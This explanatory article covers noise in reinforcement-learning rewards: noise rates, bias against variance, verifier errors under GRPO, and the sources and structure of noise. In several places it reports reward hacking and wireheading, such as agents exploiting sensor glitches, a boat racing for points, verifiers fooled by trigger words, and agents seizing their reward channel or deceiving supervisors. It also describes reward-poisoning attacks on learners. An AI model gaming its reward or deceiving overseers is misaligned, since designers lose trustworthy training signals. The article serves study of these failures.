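# Noisy reward signals in reinforcement learning: kinds of noise and why noise rates are hard to measure

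## True rewards, observed rewards and noise

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error from a number, the reward, that it receives after it acts. Designers use it when they can recognise good behaviour more easily than they can specify how to produce it, for example in walking robots, game players and language models that work through mathematics problems. The reward can be wrong because a sensor misreads, a person or program misjudges the work, or an adversary tampers with the signal. The ordinary learning procedure doesn't identify wrong rewards, so the agent learns from them just as it does from correct ones.

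### The learning loop

At each time step, the agent is in some state, chooses an action, receives a reward and moves to the next state. It chooses according to its policy, which in general gives each action a probability. If the next state and the reward depend only on the current state and action, the setup is a Markov decision process, the standard model in reinforcement learning.

In a simple example, a cleaning robot has two states, a hallway and a kitchen that never runs out of dirt. At each step, it either stays or moves to the other room. A step in the kitchen, where the robot scrubs, earns a reward of 1, and a step in the hallway earns 0. With a discount factor of 0.9, a reward one step away counts 0.9 times as much as an immediate one, and a reward two steps away counts 0.81 times as much.

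The value of a state is the total discounted reward the agent can expect from that state under a given policy. Suppose the policy is to head for the kitchen and stay there. The kitchen has a value of 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 and so on, which adds up to 10. The hallway has a value of 9, because the robot gets no reward on the first step and the kitchen's value of 10 is then discounted by 0.9. Many algorithms learn a related number, the Q-value, for each pair of state and action. In the hallway, moving has a Q-value of 9, while staying one more step before moving has a Q-value of 8.1, so moving is better.

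A policy's regret is how much less reward it earns than the best policy. Over ten steps that begin in the hallway, the best policy earns 9. A robot that flips a coin at every step to decide whether to move earns 4.5 on average, so its regret is 4.5. When rewards can be wrong, it matters which reward we use to measure regret. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) uses the reward the designers meant to give, not the reward the agent received.

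### Two rewards instead of one

Because the robot cannot observe its designers' intentions, a camera films it and sends a reward of 1 when the image looks like scrubbing and 0 otherwise. The true reward, r*, is the reward the designers intend for the agent's behavior, and usually nobody observes it during training. The observed reward, r̃, is the reward the agent receives.

With only the values 0 and 1 in play, the camera can err in two ways. A false positive gives a reward to bad behaviour, and a false negative denies one to good behaviour. Each has a rate, for which Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, use these symbols:

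- ρ0 = P(r̃ = 1 given r* = 0), the false-positive rate
- ρ1 = P(r̃ = 0 given r* = 1), the false-negative rate

Let the camera report scrubbing on 20 percent of hallway steps and miss it on 10 percent of kitchen steps, and let the robot spend 400 of its first 1,000 steps in the kitchen. The average outcome looks like this:

| | Observed 1 | Observed 0 |
|---|---|---|
| True reward 1 (400 steps) | 360 (probability 0.9) | 40 (ρ1 = 0.1) |
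| True reward 0 (600 steps) | 120 (ρ0 = 0.2) | 480 (probability 0.8) |

The four probabilities form the confusion matrix. Its determinant, which statisticians call Youden's J, is 1 − ρ0 − ρ1, or 0.7 here. It is 1 for a perfect grader and 0 for one whose verdicts carry no information. *Reinforcement Learning with Perturbed Rewards* (Wang, Liu and Li, 2020) extends the matrix to any finite number of reward levels, with one row for each true level and one column for each observed level. For a pendulum-balancing task with continuous rewards, the paper divides the reward range into 17 intervals, giving a 17-by-17 matrix with 272 error probabilities.

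The noise rate ρ1 is the share of good work that receives a zero, which is easily confused with the share of zeros that are mistakes. In the table, ρ1 is 10 percent, but only 40 of the 520 zeros, about 8 percent, went to good work. If the robot improves until it spends 900 of 1,000 steps in the kitchen, the same camera, with unchanged noise rates, produces 170 zeros, of which 90, or 53 percent, are mistakes. The 38 percent figure that Cai and colleagues use to illustrate false negatives is likewise the share of rejected answers that were correct. It does not give ρ1 unless one also knows how many correct answers the checker accepted.

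A single pair of rates also assumes that the camera errs equally often everywhere. Suppose the hallway has a sunlit alcove where glare makes the camera report scrubbing on every step. A robot that goes from the hallway to the alcove and stays there collects a total observed reward of 9.2 on average over ten steps, against 8.3 for the kitchen. Its true reward is 0 and its regret is 9, the largest possible. Everitt and colleagues give a similar example, in which a house robot finds that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor. They model it with a corruption function that can change the reward differently in each state. An average ρ0 for the robot in the alcove would be 0.92 over those ten steps, up from 0.2, but it would depend on where the robot goes as much as on the camera.

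### Variance, bias and plain luck

Some errors average out if the agent gathers enough experience. Suppose the camera added a random number with mean zero and standard deviation 0.3 to each kitchen reward. A single reading would be unreliable, but the average of a hundred would usually fall within a few hundredths of the true reward, 1. This scatter around the right answer is variance. The kitchen readings from the camera in the table also have a standard deviation of 0.3, and their average settles just as quickly, but it settles at 0.9. The difference of 0.1 is bias, which more data does not reduce.

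Timor, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2026), in *On Training in Imagination*, work out what the difference means for REINFORCE, a basic method for improving a policy. REINFORCE runs the policy several times and makes each action more or less probable according to the rewards that followed it. The average over K runs estimates the policy gradient, the direction in which a small change of policy raises reward fastest. If every reward carries independent noise with mean zero and variance σ², the estimate still points the right way on average, and the noise adds at most

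σ²HW² / (K(1 − γ)²)

to its variance, where H is the number of steps in a run, γ is the discount factor and W² bounds how sensitive the policy's action probabilities are to its parameters. Twice as many runs halve this bound. For a reward with a bias b that depends on state and action, the expected squared error of the estimate has two parts: a variance that again shrinks with K, and the squared length of the gradient of the total expected bias. K does not appear in the second part.

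That second part has a useful corollary. What does the damage is the way the bias changes with the agent's behaviour. A camera that added 0.2 to every reward in both rooms would be biased, yet over a fixed number of steps every policy would gain the same amount and the ranking of policies would stand. The camera in the table comes close to this. On average it pays 0.9 in the kitchen and 0.2 in the hallway, so the difference between the rooms shrinks from 1 to 0.7 but keeps its sign. In general, for errors that depend only on the true reward,

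average of r̃ given r* = ρ0 + (1 − ρ0 − ρ1) r*.

The alcove's bias can do harm because the robot can collect it by going there. Even a uniform bias can do harm if the agent can choose how long a run lasts, because each extra step adds the bonus or penalty again.

Wang and colleagues found a similar problem in CartPole, a simulated task in which the agent moves a cart to keep a pole upright and earns +1 for every step. They changed some of those rewards to −1. If more than half are flipped, the average reward per step is negative, so the agent can improve its observed total by letting the pole fall. In these experiments, agents that only averaged their rewards to reduce variance had large regret and generally did not reach the best policy. Correcting the bias by replacing each observed reward with one whose average equals the true reward overcame this problem.

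Averaging works well on some kinds of noise, such as zero-mean Gaussian noise. In *Reward Estimation for Variance Reduction in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Romoff, Henderson and colleagues (2018) added such noise to the rewards of four simulated robots and trained the agents on a learned estimate of the expected reward instead of the raw rewards. At the highest noise level, the estimate improved results by 176 percent on average, relative to the best baseline's margin over random behaviour. Without noise, it worsened results by about 8 percent.

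Rewards can vary without error. Suppose a slot machine takes one coin per pull and pays out ten coins on one pull in ten, on average. The true reward is random, with an average of zero per pull, and a player who loses nine times in a row has really lost nine coins. An error occurs only when the recorded reward differs from the true one, for example when the counter registers coins that never dropped.

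Randomness in the true reward and noise in the observed reward can look identical in the data. Suppose one machine pays a coin on 30 percent of pulls and has a perfect counter, while another never pays but has a counter that wrongly registers a coin on 30 percent of pulls. Both produce the same stream of ones and zeros. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this problem and restrict their method for estimating noise rates to tasks in which the same action in the same state always earns the same true reward.

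### Verifiers and groups of answers

In much current work on language models, the observed reward comes from a verifier, an automated grader that accepts or rejects an answer. *Tulu 3* (2024), a published recipe for training language models, introduced the name "reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards". Earlier work scored answers with a reward model, a second neural network that imitates human preferences, which *Tulu 3* replaced with a fixed check. For school mathematics problems, a program extracts the last number in the response and compares it with the answer key. A correct answer earns 10 points and any other answer earns 0. Most later work uses 1 and 0.

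In the robot example's terms, the state is the question, the action is the whole written answer, and the run ends after one step. The policy is the model's probability distribution over answers. The value of a question is the chance that the model answers it correctly.

The usual training algorithm is group relative policy optimization, or GRPO, which *On the optimization dynamics of RLVR* (2025) calls the "workhorse" for this kind of training. It comes from *DeepSeekMath* (2024), where a learned reward model still did the scoring. An older algorithm, proximal policy optimization, which *Tulu 3* used, trains a further network of about the policy's size to estimate values. GRPO does without that network. It samples several answers to the same question (64 in *DeepSeekMath*) and takes their average reward as the yardstick. Each answer's advantage is

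advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation.

The model then becomes more likely to produce each token (word fragment) of an answer with a positive advantage and less likely to produce those of an answer with a negative one. A clipping rule discourages large changes in a single update, and an optional penalty discourages drift from a reference model.

In this example, a model gives a group of four answers to the question "If 12 of the 36 pupils in a class year walk to school, what fraction is that?" The answer key has 1/3, and the verifier compares text, so it would reject 12/36 even though the fractions are equal. Cai and colleagues give 12/36 against 1/3 as a typical false negative.

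| Answer | True reward | Advantage if marked correctly | Observed reward | Advantage received |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/3 | 1 | +1 | 1 | +1.73 |
| 12/36 | 1 | +1 | 0 | −0.58 |
| 1/4 | 0 | −1 | 0 | −0.58 |
| 3 | 0 | −1 | 0 | −0.58 |

The observed rewards average 0.25 and have a standard deviation of 0.433, so the accepted answer gets an advantage of 0.75/0.433 ≈ 1.73 and the other three get −0.25/0.433 ≈ −0.58. One wrong mark has changed all four advantages. The model learns to avoid a correct answer and to favour the key's notation more strongly than it should. The two incorrect answers are also penalised less than they should be.

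If all answers in a group receive the same reward, every advantage is zero and the group provides no learning signal. *RePO* (2025) notes this limitation for questions that are far too easy or too hard. A verifier error can also remove the signal, by rejecting the only correct answer in a group. If all four answers are wrong and the verifier accepts one, that answer receives an advantage of +1.73, although every advantage should have been zero.

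Real verifiers differ in which of these errors they make. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, reports a rule-based checker with 10.4 percent false negatives and no false positives on a set of competition problems. A language model in the same role had 16.2 percent false negatives and 33.6 percent false positives. Youden's J is about 0.90 for the rule-based checker and 0.50 for the language model.

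### How the question arose

For a long time researchers treated reward noise mainly as a problem of variance. Wang and colleagues name four works that rely on unbiased noise, by Pendrith and Ryan (1997), Strens (2000), Moreno and colleagues (2006) and Romoff and colleagues. The description does not fully fit Romoff and colleagues, who also ran experiments with biased noise. In these, a random number between −1 and 1 replaced the reward with some probability, which pulls the average observed reward towards zero. But they still used averaging as their remedy, which addresses variance.

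Everitt and colleagues took the opposite starting point in 2017 and allowed the observed reward to differ from the true one in any way. Their framework covers sensor faults, hijacked reward channels and badly chosen reward functions. One of their cases is a boat-racing game in which an agent circled a lagoon, hitting the same targets repeatedly, and scored highly without winning the race. They proved that no agent can guarantee good results without some assumption about how the reward is corrupted.

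Wang and colleagues, who first circulated their paper in 2018, allow noise to be biased but require it to follow the same confusion matrix in every state. This assumption makes correction possible, but it excludes errors that depend on the state, as in the alcove example. In 2025, Cai and colleagues applied the two-rate version to verifiers. They acknowledge that a verifier's errors can depend on the content of an answer, and they treat ρ0 and ρ1 as effective averages when that happens.

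## Three sources of noise and four kinds of dependence

Two average noise rates may be enough to describe a grader, depending on the errors being averaged. We can sort these errors by their cause or by what makes them more or less likely.

### Where errors come from

Wang and colleagues sort by cause and list three kinds of noise:

- Inherent noise comes from physical conditions. Temperature and lighting affect a robot's sensors, and therefore the rewards they report.
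- Application-specific noise comes from the way a particular task supplies its rewards. When people teach an agent, for example, different instructors may give very different feedback.
- Adversarial noise comes from someone who interferes on purpose.

From here on, the first two sources are called environmental noise and task-specific noise. Wang and colleagues' example of task-specific noise includes only human instructors, but answer checkers and test suites do the same job, so the term also covers their errors here.

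For the differences between instructors, they cite *Learning Something from Nothing*, in which Loftin, Peng and colleagues criticise earlier work for assuming that all trainers give feedback in the same way. One trainer may praise correct actions and ignore incorrect ones, while another ignores correct actions and scolds incorrect ones. Silence then means disapproval from the first trainer and approval from the second. Both trainers are consistent, and their feedback is noisy only when an agent treats it as coming from one person.

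Their example of adversarial noise alters the policy's observations and leaves the rewards correct. In *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies*, Huang, Papernot and colleagues (2017) took policies that had finished training on four Atari games and slightly altered each image before the policy received it. In Pong, one such change added a fake ball below the real one, and the policy missed the real ball and lost the point. In many cases, changing each pixel by at most a thousandth of its range cut the score by half or more. The lost points were real, so the observed reward equalled the true reward throughout, and the policy was no longer learning from it. The same method would create reward noise if someone used it during training on an image that the grader reads.

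*Adaptive Reward-Poisoning Attacks against Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Ma and colleagues, 2020) gives a better example, in which a chatbot learns from the sentiment of its users' replies. When it compliments a hostile user, the user answers angrily to make the compliment look like a mistake. Unlike Huang and colleagues' attack, this one changes the policy itself.

### What errors depend on

The second way to sort noise is by how the probability of an error varies, regardless of what causes the error. In the table, s is the state and a is the action. For a language model, these are the question and the response.

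| The error depends on | Probability of error | Class in the label-noise literature |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | p | Noisy completely at random |
| The true reward only | p(r*) | Noisy at random |
| The state or response | p(r*, s, a) | Noisy not at random |
| The learner | p(r*, s, a, training so far) | None |

The class names come from *Classification in the Presence of Label Noise* (Frénay and Verleysen, 2014), a survey of research on programs that learn categories from examples, some of which are mislabeled. Frénay and Verleysen adapted the scheme from a classification of missing data.

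If the error depends on nothing and rewards are 0 or 1, both noise rates equal p and Youden's J is 1 − 2p, which falls to 0 at p = 1/2. The cleaning robot's camera has two different noise rates, so its errors depend on the true reward. Frénay and Verleysen give a medical example. A biopsy may be too invasive to perform on the healthy comparison group in a study, so doctors give that group a weaker test and mislabel its members more often than the patients.

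In the sunlit alcove, where glare always triggers a reward, the noise depends on the state. In classification, such errors are common where two categories resemble each other, as when a speech recogniser confuses similar-sounding words. Frénay and Verleysen point out that the average error rate can be close to zero even when errors are frequent in some regions.

An error depends on the learner if its probability changes with the agent's training so far, even when the state, the action and the true reward stay the same. The errors in the alcove don't depend on the learner, because training changes how often the robot goes there but not what the glare does on each visit. An attacker who can read the robot's Q-values can cause errors that do. Suppose he wants the robot to stay in the hallway, and rewards it for staying only as long as its Q-value for moving is higher. The same action in the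 same place can then earn a reward on Monday and nothing on Friday. Zhang and colleagues call such attacks adaptive, and show that under some conditions they need far fewer steps than attacks that depend only on the state, the action and the next state.

Frénay and Verleysen's survey of label noise has no class for this. It excludes malicious errors. Also, a classifier usually learns from labels that people assigned before training began, so the labels can't depend on what it has learned.

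Each kind of dependence includes the ones above it as special cases. A single confusion matrix can describe errors that depend on nothing or only on the true reward, and these are the errors that count as random in the study of verifiers. Everitt and colleagues' corruption function and the general definition Wang and colleagues start from also cover dependence on the state, but neither covers dependence on the learner's training so far.

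### The two divisions together

The two divisions are largely independent of each other, as the following examples show.

| Source | Nothing | True reward only | State or response | Learner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Environmental | Interference flips one reading in ten | A camera misses 10% of scrubbing and reports it on 20% of other steps | Standing in the shower short-circuits the reward sensor | Steam from weeks of scrubbing fogs the lens |
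| Task-specific | A teacher presses the wrong button one time in twenty | A strict teacher never praises bad work but overlooks some good work | A checker rejects 12/36 because the key has 1/3; a program misreads a person's actions in one state | A teacher stops praising what the agent already does well |
| Adversarial | An intruder reverses every reward | An intruder deletes a third of the 1s | An attacker pays a bonus for one action in one state | An attacker pays only until the Q-values suit him |
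| None of the three | – | – | An agent takes over its own reward channel; a boat collects points without racing | – |

Four of these examples come from Everitt and colleagues, and all four belong in the column for the state or response:

- The shower is their case of sensory error and is clearly environmental.
- The misread actions come from an agent that infers what a person wants by watching them. It wrongly concludes that the person likes being in a certain state. The person did nothing wrong, but the program that turns actions into rewards works as a grader, so the error is task-specific.
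- In wireheading, the agent hijacks the channel that delivers its reward and gives itself the maximum.
- In the boat race, the score was computed correctly but didn't express what the designers wanted.

The last two don't clearly fit any of the three sources. Everitt and colleagues also considered the assumption that observed rewards are never far from true ones, and noted that all four cases violate it. The table omits the size of an error, which can matter as much as its cause.

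Knowing the source of an error helps to find someone who can fix it. Suppose a camera and a human supervisor each miss 10 percent of the robot's scrubbing, at random. The robot would learn the same thing from either one, but the repairs differ. Cleaning the lens may fix the camera, while the supervisor may need a better view or a rest. If an intruder is deleting the rewards, someone has to block the intruder's access.

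What an error does to learning depends much more on its structure. Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, trained language models to add and subtract decimal numbers, using a verifier to which they had added errors. All the errors came from the same source, the verifier, but their effects differed:

- Random errors, with a false-positive rate of 20 percent or a false-negative rate of 50 percent, slowed training but hardly changed the final performance.
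- A verifier that rejected correct answers in a particular format also only caused a delay, because the model learned to avoid the format.
- When the verifier accepted any answer containing the word "Certainly", performance stopped improving at a level below that of normal training.
- When the word was "python", the share of correct answers fell almost to zero.

The last three verifiers all belong in the same cell of the table, so the four kinds of dependence are too coarse to predict the outcome. The outcome also depends on whether the error is a false positive or a false negative, and whether the behaviour that triggers it interferes with solving the task.

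### Three hard cases

The first hard case is a sensor that reads high only in sunlight. The source of the noise is clearly environmental, but its structure depends on the building and on what the agent can observe. Suppose the hallway has a window, the sun shines 30 percent of the time, and the hallway camera reports scrubbing on every step when it does. If the home has only a hallway and a kitchen, the true reward is 0 in the hallway and nowhere else, so dependence on the state is equivalent to dependence on the true reward. The false-positive rate is 0.3, and one confusion matrix describes the camera.

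Suppose there is also a windowless pantry with nothing to scrub. The false-positive rate in the pantry is 0, so the average now depends on where the robot goes, as it did with the alcove.

Now suppose the designers add a light meter to the robot's state, and the kitchen camera misses 10 percent of scrubbing. Without the meter, the robot compares an average reward of 0.3 in the hallway with 0.9 in the kitchen and stays in the kitchen. With the meter, it can learn that the hallway reward is 1 when the sun is out, so it has a reason to leave the kitchen if the sun stays out long enough to make the trip worthwhile. The camera hasn't changed, but the extra information has turned a fairly harmless error into one the robot can exploit.

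Sunlight also produces errors in long runs. A hundred readings from one sunny hour are wrong in the same way, so averaging them doesn't remove the error. Frénay and Verleysen assume that labelling errors are independent of one another, and none of the four kinds of dependence covers such runs.

Noise from a tired teacher is harder to classify. Li, Dibeklioğlu and colleagues report in *Towards Learning from Implicit Human Reward* that earlier research found people give plenty of feedback early in training and very little later. If the agent treats silence as a reward of 0, the false-negative rate rises as the session goes on.

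If the cause is fatigue, the error depends on time, which isn't among the four kinds of dependence. We could add the time to the state, or keep the confusion matrix and let its entries change. Wang and colleagues tested the second option in a small task where one state gives a reward of 1 and the others give 0. They changed the noise rates after 10,000, 30,000 and 50,000 steps. The false-positive rate went from 0.1 to 0.2, then to 0.3 and back to 0.1, while the false-negative rate went from 0.3 to 0.1 and then to 0.2. Their method re-estimates the rates from recent rewards only, and it adjusted after each change.

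But the teacher may also be giving less praise because the agent has improved. *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2017) found that the agent's current policy influences the numbers people give it, so feedback can depend on the learner even without an attacker. To tell this apart from fatigue, we could bring in an untrained agent late in the day. If the praise returns, the teacher was responding to the agent.

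The silence may not even be an error. *Recent Advances in Leveraging Human Guidance for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* (2021), a survey, describes two ways of interpreting feedback. If feedback rates an action by a fixed standard, silence after a good action is a false negative. If it measures how much better the action is than what the agent usually does, silence is the correct response to a good action that has become routine, because the action is no better than usual.

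In the last case, a software bug and an attacker produce identical rewards. Suppose both reverse every reward, which Wang and colleagues mention as an attack their model covers. An algorithm that receives the same rewards in the same states learns the same policy, whatever the cause. This error has the simplest possible structure, since its probability is always 1, but it does the most damage, because the agent learns to do the opposite of what its designers want. It is also the easiest error to correct once the designers know about it, by reversing every reward again.

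After a repair, a bug normally stays fixed, but an attacker who loses one way in may look for another. He may also have been adapting all along without leaving any sign of it. If he rewards the robot for staying in the hallway until the Q-values suit him, his rewards look the same up to that point as those from a bug that adds a bonus there. So someone who infers the structure of future rewards from past ones can get it wrong, and knowing the source of the noise helps to avoid that mistake. Frénay and Verleysen make a similar point about label noise. Its source need not matter to those who study only its consequences, but it may matter to those who build a model of the noise into a learning algorithm.

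### Are the three sources enough?

Wang and colleagues' list is incomplete, though they don't claim otherwise. It omits wireheading, which comes from the agent itself. We could call the agent an adversary, but its designers can't shut it out as they would an intruder, because it is the system they are training. Everitt and colleagues also mention supervisors who are deceived or improperly influenced. If the agent deceives a supervisor, the error passes through a person who may be judging honestly.

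Frénay and Verleysen's list of noise sources shows further gaps. They name insufficient information, mistakes by experts, subjective judgments, and errors in recording or transmitting data. They cite estimates that about 5 percent of the entries in real-world databases contain encoding errors when nobody takes special measures to prevent them. A reward corrupted on its way to the agent comes from neither lighting nor a teacher's mistake, though we could stretch the environmental category to include it.

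Subjective judgments are a more serious problem. Experts who read electrocardiograms seldom agree on exactly where a pattern in the signal begins and ends. If no fact settles who is right, there is no single true reward. Neither division then applies, because both define an error as a departure from the true reward.

The sources also overlap. Zhang and colleagues give the example of Tay, a chatbot that a group of Twitter users deliberately taught to make racist and misogynistic remarks shortly after its release. The noise was task-specific because it came from the people who were supposed to teach Tay, and adversarial because they supplied it on purpose. The categories overlap because "environmental" and "task-specific" describe where an error enters, while "adversarial" describes whether someone intended it. A stricter scheme would classify every error by both origin and intent, so a dirty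 lens and a lens that someone has painted over would both be sensor errors, one accidental and the other deliberate.

The best reason to distinguish the three sources is that designers can't test for them all in the same way. They can test a sensor under known light before training starts, and they can compare two teachers' grades for the same behaviour. These tests reveal little about an attacker, who can behave well during the test and change methods afterwards. This is a good reason to treat intentional errors separately, even though they overlap with the other sources.

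The source is also usually easier to identify than the structure. Frénay and Kabán (2014) wrote in *A Comprehensive Introduction to Label Noise* that it was not yet clear when each of the three label-noise classes is the most realistic. An engineer who installs a camera knows from the start that it is exposed to sunlight and dirt. To learn whether its errors vary with the room or with the robot's training, she has to compare its readings with the true rewards in many situations.

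## Environmental noise

Readings from the engineer's camera may scatter around the correct value, drift away from it as the lens gets dirty, arrive late or go missing. The camera may also record events that never happened, or fail only in one place. Having the robot take more readings reveals only some of these errors.

### Scatter with mean zero

Suppose the camera adds a random error to each true reward. The errors average zero, and each is independent of the others and of what the robot did. The observed return (the total discounted reward of a run) is then the true return plus the discounted sum of the errors. This sum averages zero, so the errors don't change any policy's expected return or which policy is best.

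For the same reason, REINFORCE's gradient estimates are still correct on average. REINFORCE multiplies each return by a factor that is independent of the errors, so the errors' contribution to the estimate also averages zero.

Environmental noise makes single gradient estimates less reliable. Suppose a robot chooses once between scrubbing (worth 1) and idling (worth 0), and currently picks each half the time. With the usual logistic formula for its probabilities, REINFORCE's estimate is half the reward if the robot scrubbed and minus half the reward if it idled. The estimate averages 0.25, and without noise its standard deviation is also 0.25. Reward errors with a standard deviation of 1 raise this to 0.56, and about a third of single estimates then have the wrong sign. Over 100 runs, the standard deviation of the average estimate is 0.056, so its sign is almost always right.

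Averaging reduces noise because the variances of independent errors add up. If each error has variance σ², the sum of n errors has variance nσ². Dividing the sum by n divides its variance by n², so the average has variance σ²/n and standard deviation σ/√n. Halving the standard deviation therefore takes four times as many readings. Positive correlation between errors limits how much averaging can help. When every pair of readings has a correlation of 0.25, the standard deviation of the average never drops below half that of a single reading.

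### Better readings or more of them

If accurate readings cost more, designers with a fixed budget have to choose between a few good ones and many poor ones. Timor and colleagues work out this choice for REINFORCE. Let c be the price of the reward readings for one run, and σ²(c) the noise variance at that price. A budget B then pays for B/c runs. Putting B/c in place of K in their bound on the variance that noise adds gives

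c σ²(c) × HW² / (B(1 − γ)²).

Only the first part, c σ²(c), depends on the price, so the designers should choose the price that makes it smallest. Timor and colleagues consider three cases:

- The variance falls as a power of the price, in proportion to 1/cᵖ. If p is above 1, the most accurate readings are the best buy. If p is below 1, the cheapest are. If p is exactly 1, the price makes no difference.
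- The variance has a floor that no amount of money can lower. The cheapest readings are then best, and the designers should rely on the number of runs.
- The variance falls in a straight line and reaches zero at some finite price. Either extreme is then good, and half the full price is the worst choice.

Averaging several readings of the same reward is an example of p = 1, provided the errors are independent. Two readings take twice the resources of one and halve the variance, so the designers could equally well have used those resources for twice as many runs.

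Timor and colleagues prove these results but don't test them in experiments, and the results concern only an upper bound on the variance that comes from noise. The budget covers only the readings, but each run on a physical robot also takes time and causes wear, which favours fewer runs with better readings. However, the gradient estimate varies even when the rewards are perfect, as in the scrubbing example. More runs reduce this part of the variance, while better readings have no effect on it.

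### Picking the highest reading

Even when every reading is right on average, an agent that picks the highest one will tend to overrate its choice. Suppose ten actions are all worth 0, and the agent has one reading of each, with a standard normal error (mean 0, standard deviation 1). The highest of the ten readings averages 1.54. An eleventh action is safe, and the agent knows that it is worth 0.5. It still picks one of the worthless actions whenever at least one of them reads above 0.5, which happens 97.5 percent of the time. More readings of each action help:

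| Readings per action | Average of the highest estimate | How often the safe action loses |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.54 | 97.5% |
| 10 | 0.49 | 44% |
| 25 | 0.31 | 6% |
| 100 | 0.15 | almost never |

*Maxmin Q-learning* (2020) points out that overestimation gets worse with more actions, because there are more chances for one estimate to be high by luck. If every action has a true value of zero and is estimated from one reading with standard normal noise, the highest estimate averages 0.56 with two actions and 2.51 with a hundred.

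Each update in Q-learning, a standard algorithm for learning Q-values, moves the Q-value of an action towards a target, which is the reward plus the discounted maximum Q-value in the next state. Suppose the next state offers the ten worthless actions, and their Q-values are as noisy as single readings. With a discount factor of 0.9, the target is then 1.39 too high on average. Later updates pass part of this excess on to earlier states.

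Thrun and Schwartz (1993), in *Issues in Using Function Approximation for Reinforcement Learning*, identified this overestimation as a main source of the failures researchers had met in practice. They studied agents that use function approximators, such as neural networks, to generalise from states they have seen to states they haven't. The approximator's errors can cause overestimation even if the rewards contain no noise.

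The agent overestimates Q-values more in states where it has more actions to choose from or less data about them, so it can come to prefer a state with many untested actions to one that has proved good. If every Q-value were too high by the same amount, the agent would still rank its actions correctly.

According to *Double Q-learning* (van Hasselt, 2010), Q-learning can overestimate action values when rewards are noisy because it uses the highest estimated value to estimate the highest expected value. The paper's remedy, the double estimator, uses two independent sets of estimates, one to pick an action and the other to estimate its value. An action overestimated in the first set is no more likely than any other to be overestimated in the second, so if ten actions all have an expected value of 0, the result averages 0. Double Q-learning keeps two tables of Q-values and updates one at a time.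 It uses the table being updated to pick the highest-valued action in the next state and the other table to estimate that action's value.

The double estimator can underestimate the value of the best action. Suppose one action is worth 1 and another is worth 0, again with standard normal errors. The higher of two readings averages 1.20, which is above the true maximum of 1. The double estimator picks the wrong action 24 percent of the time, so it averages only 0.76. Van Hasselt acknowledges that his method sometimes underestimates, but shows that Double Q-learning still converges to the best policy.

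The remedy corrects the value that the agent passes back to earlier states, but it doesn't improve the agent's choice of action. An agent that compares the safe action with one noisy reading of each of the others will still choose badly 97.5 percent of the time. It needs more readings, and it may get them by trying an overrated action again. Each new reading has an expected value of 0, so on average it lowers the estimate.

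### Learning the average reward

In a large task, the agent may never see the same state twice, so it can't average repeated reward readings. Romoff and colleagues avoided this problem by training a neural network to minimise the squared difference between its predicted rewards and the observed ones. Predicting the average observed reward minimises this error, so the network in effect pools readings from similar states. The agent then uses the network's prediction to update its value estimates.

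In a task small enough to use a table, the predicted reward for each transition is the mean of its N reward readings, and its variance is 1/N that of a single reading. The variance of the whole update also falls, as long as the reward and the value of the next state aren't negatively correlated.

The inputs needed by a network that predicts reward depend on the environment. Some simulated robots lose reward for driving their motors too hard, and a network that receives only the state, not the action, will struggle to predict that penalty. In Atari games the state is usually enough, and extra inputs only make the prediction harder to learn.

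Romoff and colleagues' results on Atari varied widely between games. In Breakout, noise with a standard deviation of 0.4 cut the standard algorithm's average score from 252 to 7, while the version with reward prediction scored 210. In Pong, both versions scored close to random play under the same noise. In Q*bert without noise, the version with reward prediction did worse, scoring 4,639 against 7,332 for the best alternative. Each figure is an average of only three training runs, so the results for single games are rough.

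Romoff and colleagues also tested dropped readings by replacing rewards with zero at random. If a share ε of the readings goes missing everywhere, the average observed reward is (1 − ε) r*. This shrinks the expected return of every policy by the same factor, so it doesn't change their ranking. Reward prediction helped little here, and they suspect this is because the network has trouble learning from data that is mostly zeros. On the simulated robots, reward prediction made almost no difference on average when 60 to 80 percent of the rewards were missing, though it improved results by 105 percent when 95 percent were missing.

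Dropped readings do more damage if they happen in only one place. Suppose metal cabinets in the kitchen block 60 percent of the camera's signals, so that scrubbing there gives an average reward of 0.4 instead of 1. If a job in the pantry has a true reward of 0.5, it would appear better than scrubbing. A reward predictor would learn both averages accurately, and the robot would choose the pantry with more confidence than before.

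Romoff and colleagues modelled their Gaussian noise on physical sensors such as the Kinect, a depth camera, but they added it to simulated tasks themselves. Their experiments are good evidence of how a given amount of noise affects learning, but not of how much noise real robots face.

### Drift and delay

Averaging hides the errors of a drifting sensor. Suppose the camera starts accurate and then reads 0.001 lower with every step. The average of readings 401 to 500 is about 0.45 too low. If each reading also has random scatter with a standard deviation of 0.3, that average has a standard deviation of only 0.03, so it looks precise.

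If the robot visits both rooms equally often throughout the day, it can still rank them, because the camera's drift lowers both averages by the same amount. But if it works in the kitchen in the morning and the hallway in the afternoon, the drift will look like a difference between the rooms.

When a reward reading arrives late, its value is correct but the learner assigns it to the wrong step. Suppose every reward arrives one step late, and the robot explores by flipping a coin at each step to decide whether to move. Whichever room it is in now, it was equally likely to have been in the kitchen or the hallway one step earlier. The average observed reward is therefore 0.5 in both rooms, although the true rewards are 1 and 0. Q-learning that uses only the current room as its state could not learn which room has the higher reward, however long the robot explored this way.

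REINFORCE is much less affected by the delay because it credits each action with all the rewards that follow. A reward that arrives one step late still counts at 0.9 times its proper weight, unless the run ends before it arrives. The designers could also add the previous room to the robot's state, so that Q-learning could link each reward to its source.

### Misdetected events

Some rewards depend on a sequence of events. For example, a robot may have to fetch coffee and then take it to an office, so its reward at the office depends on whether it has already been to the coffee machine. Designers can describe such a task with a reward machine, a set of stages in which particular events move the robot from one stage to the next. The current stage records whether the robot has been to the coffee machine.

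Even an accurate detector can produce many false detections when the event is rare. *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments* (Parac, Nodari and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a robot on a grid of 108 cells, two of which have coffee machines. Its coffee detector is right 99 percent of the time, whether or not the robot is at a machine. Over 10,800 steps spread evenly across the grid, the robot is at a coffee machine 200 times, and the detector fires on 198 of them. It also fires on 106 of the other 10,600 steps. So only 65 percent of its detections are correct, although its false positive and false negative rates are both 1 percent. An equally accurate detector for the office, which occupies one cell, would be right only 48 percent of the times it fired.

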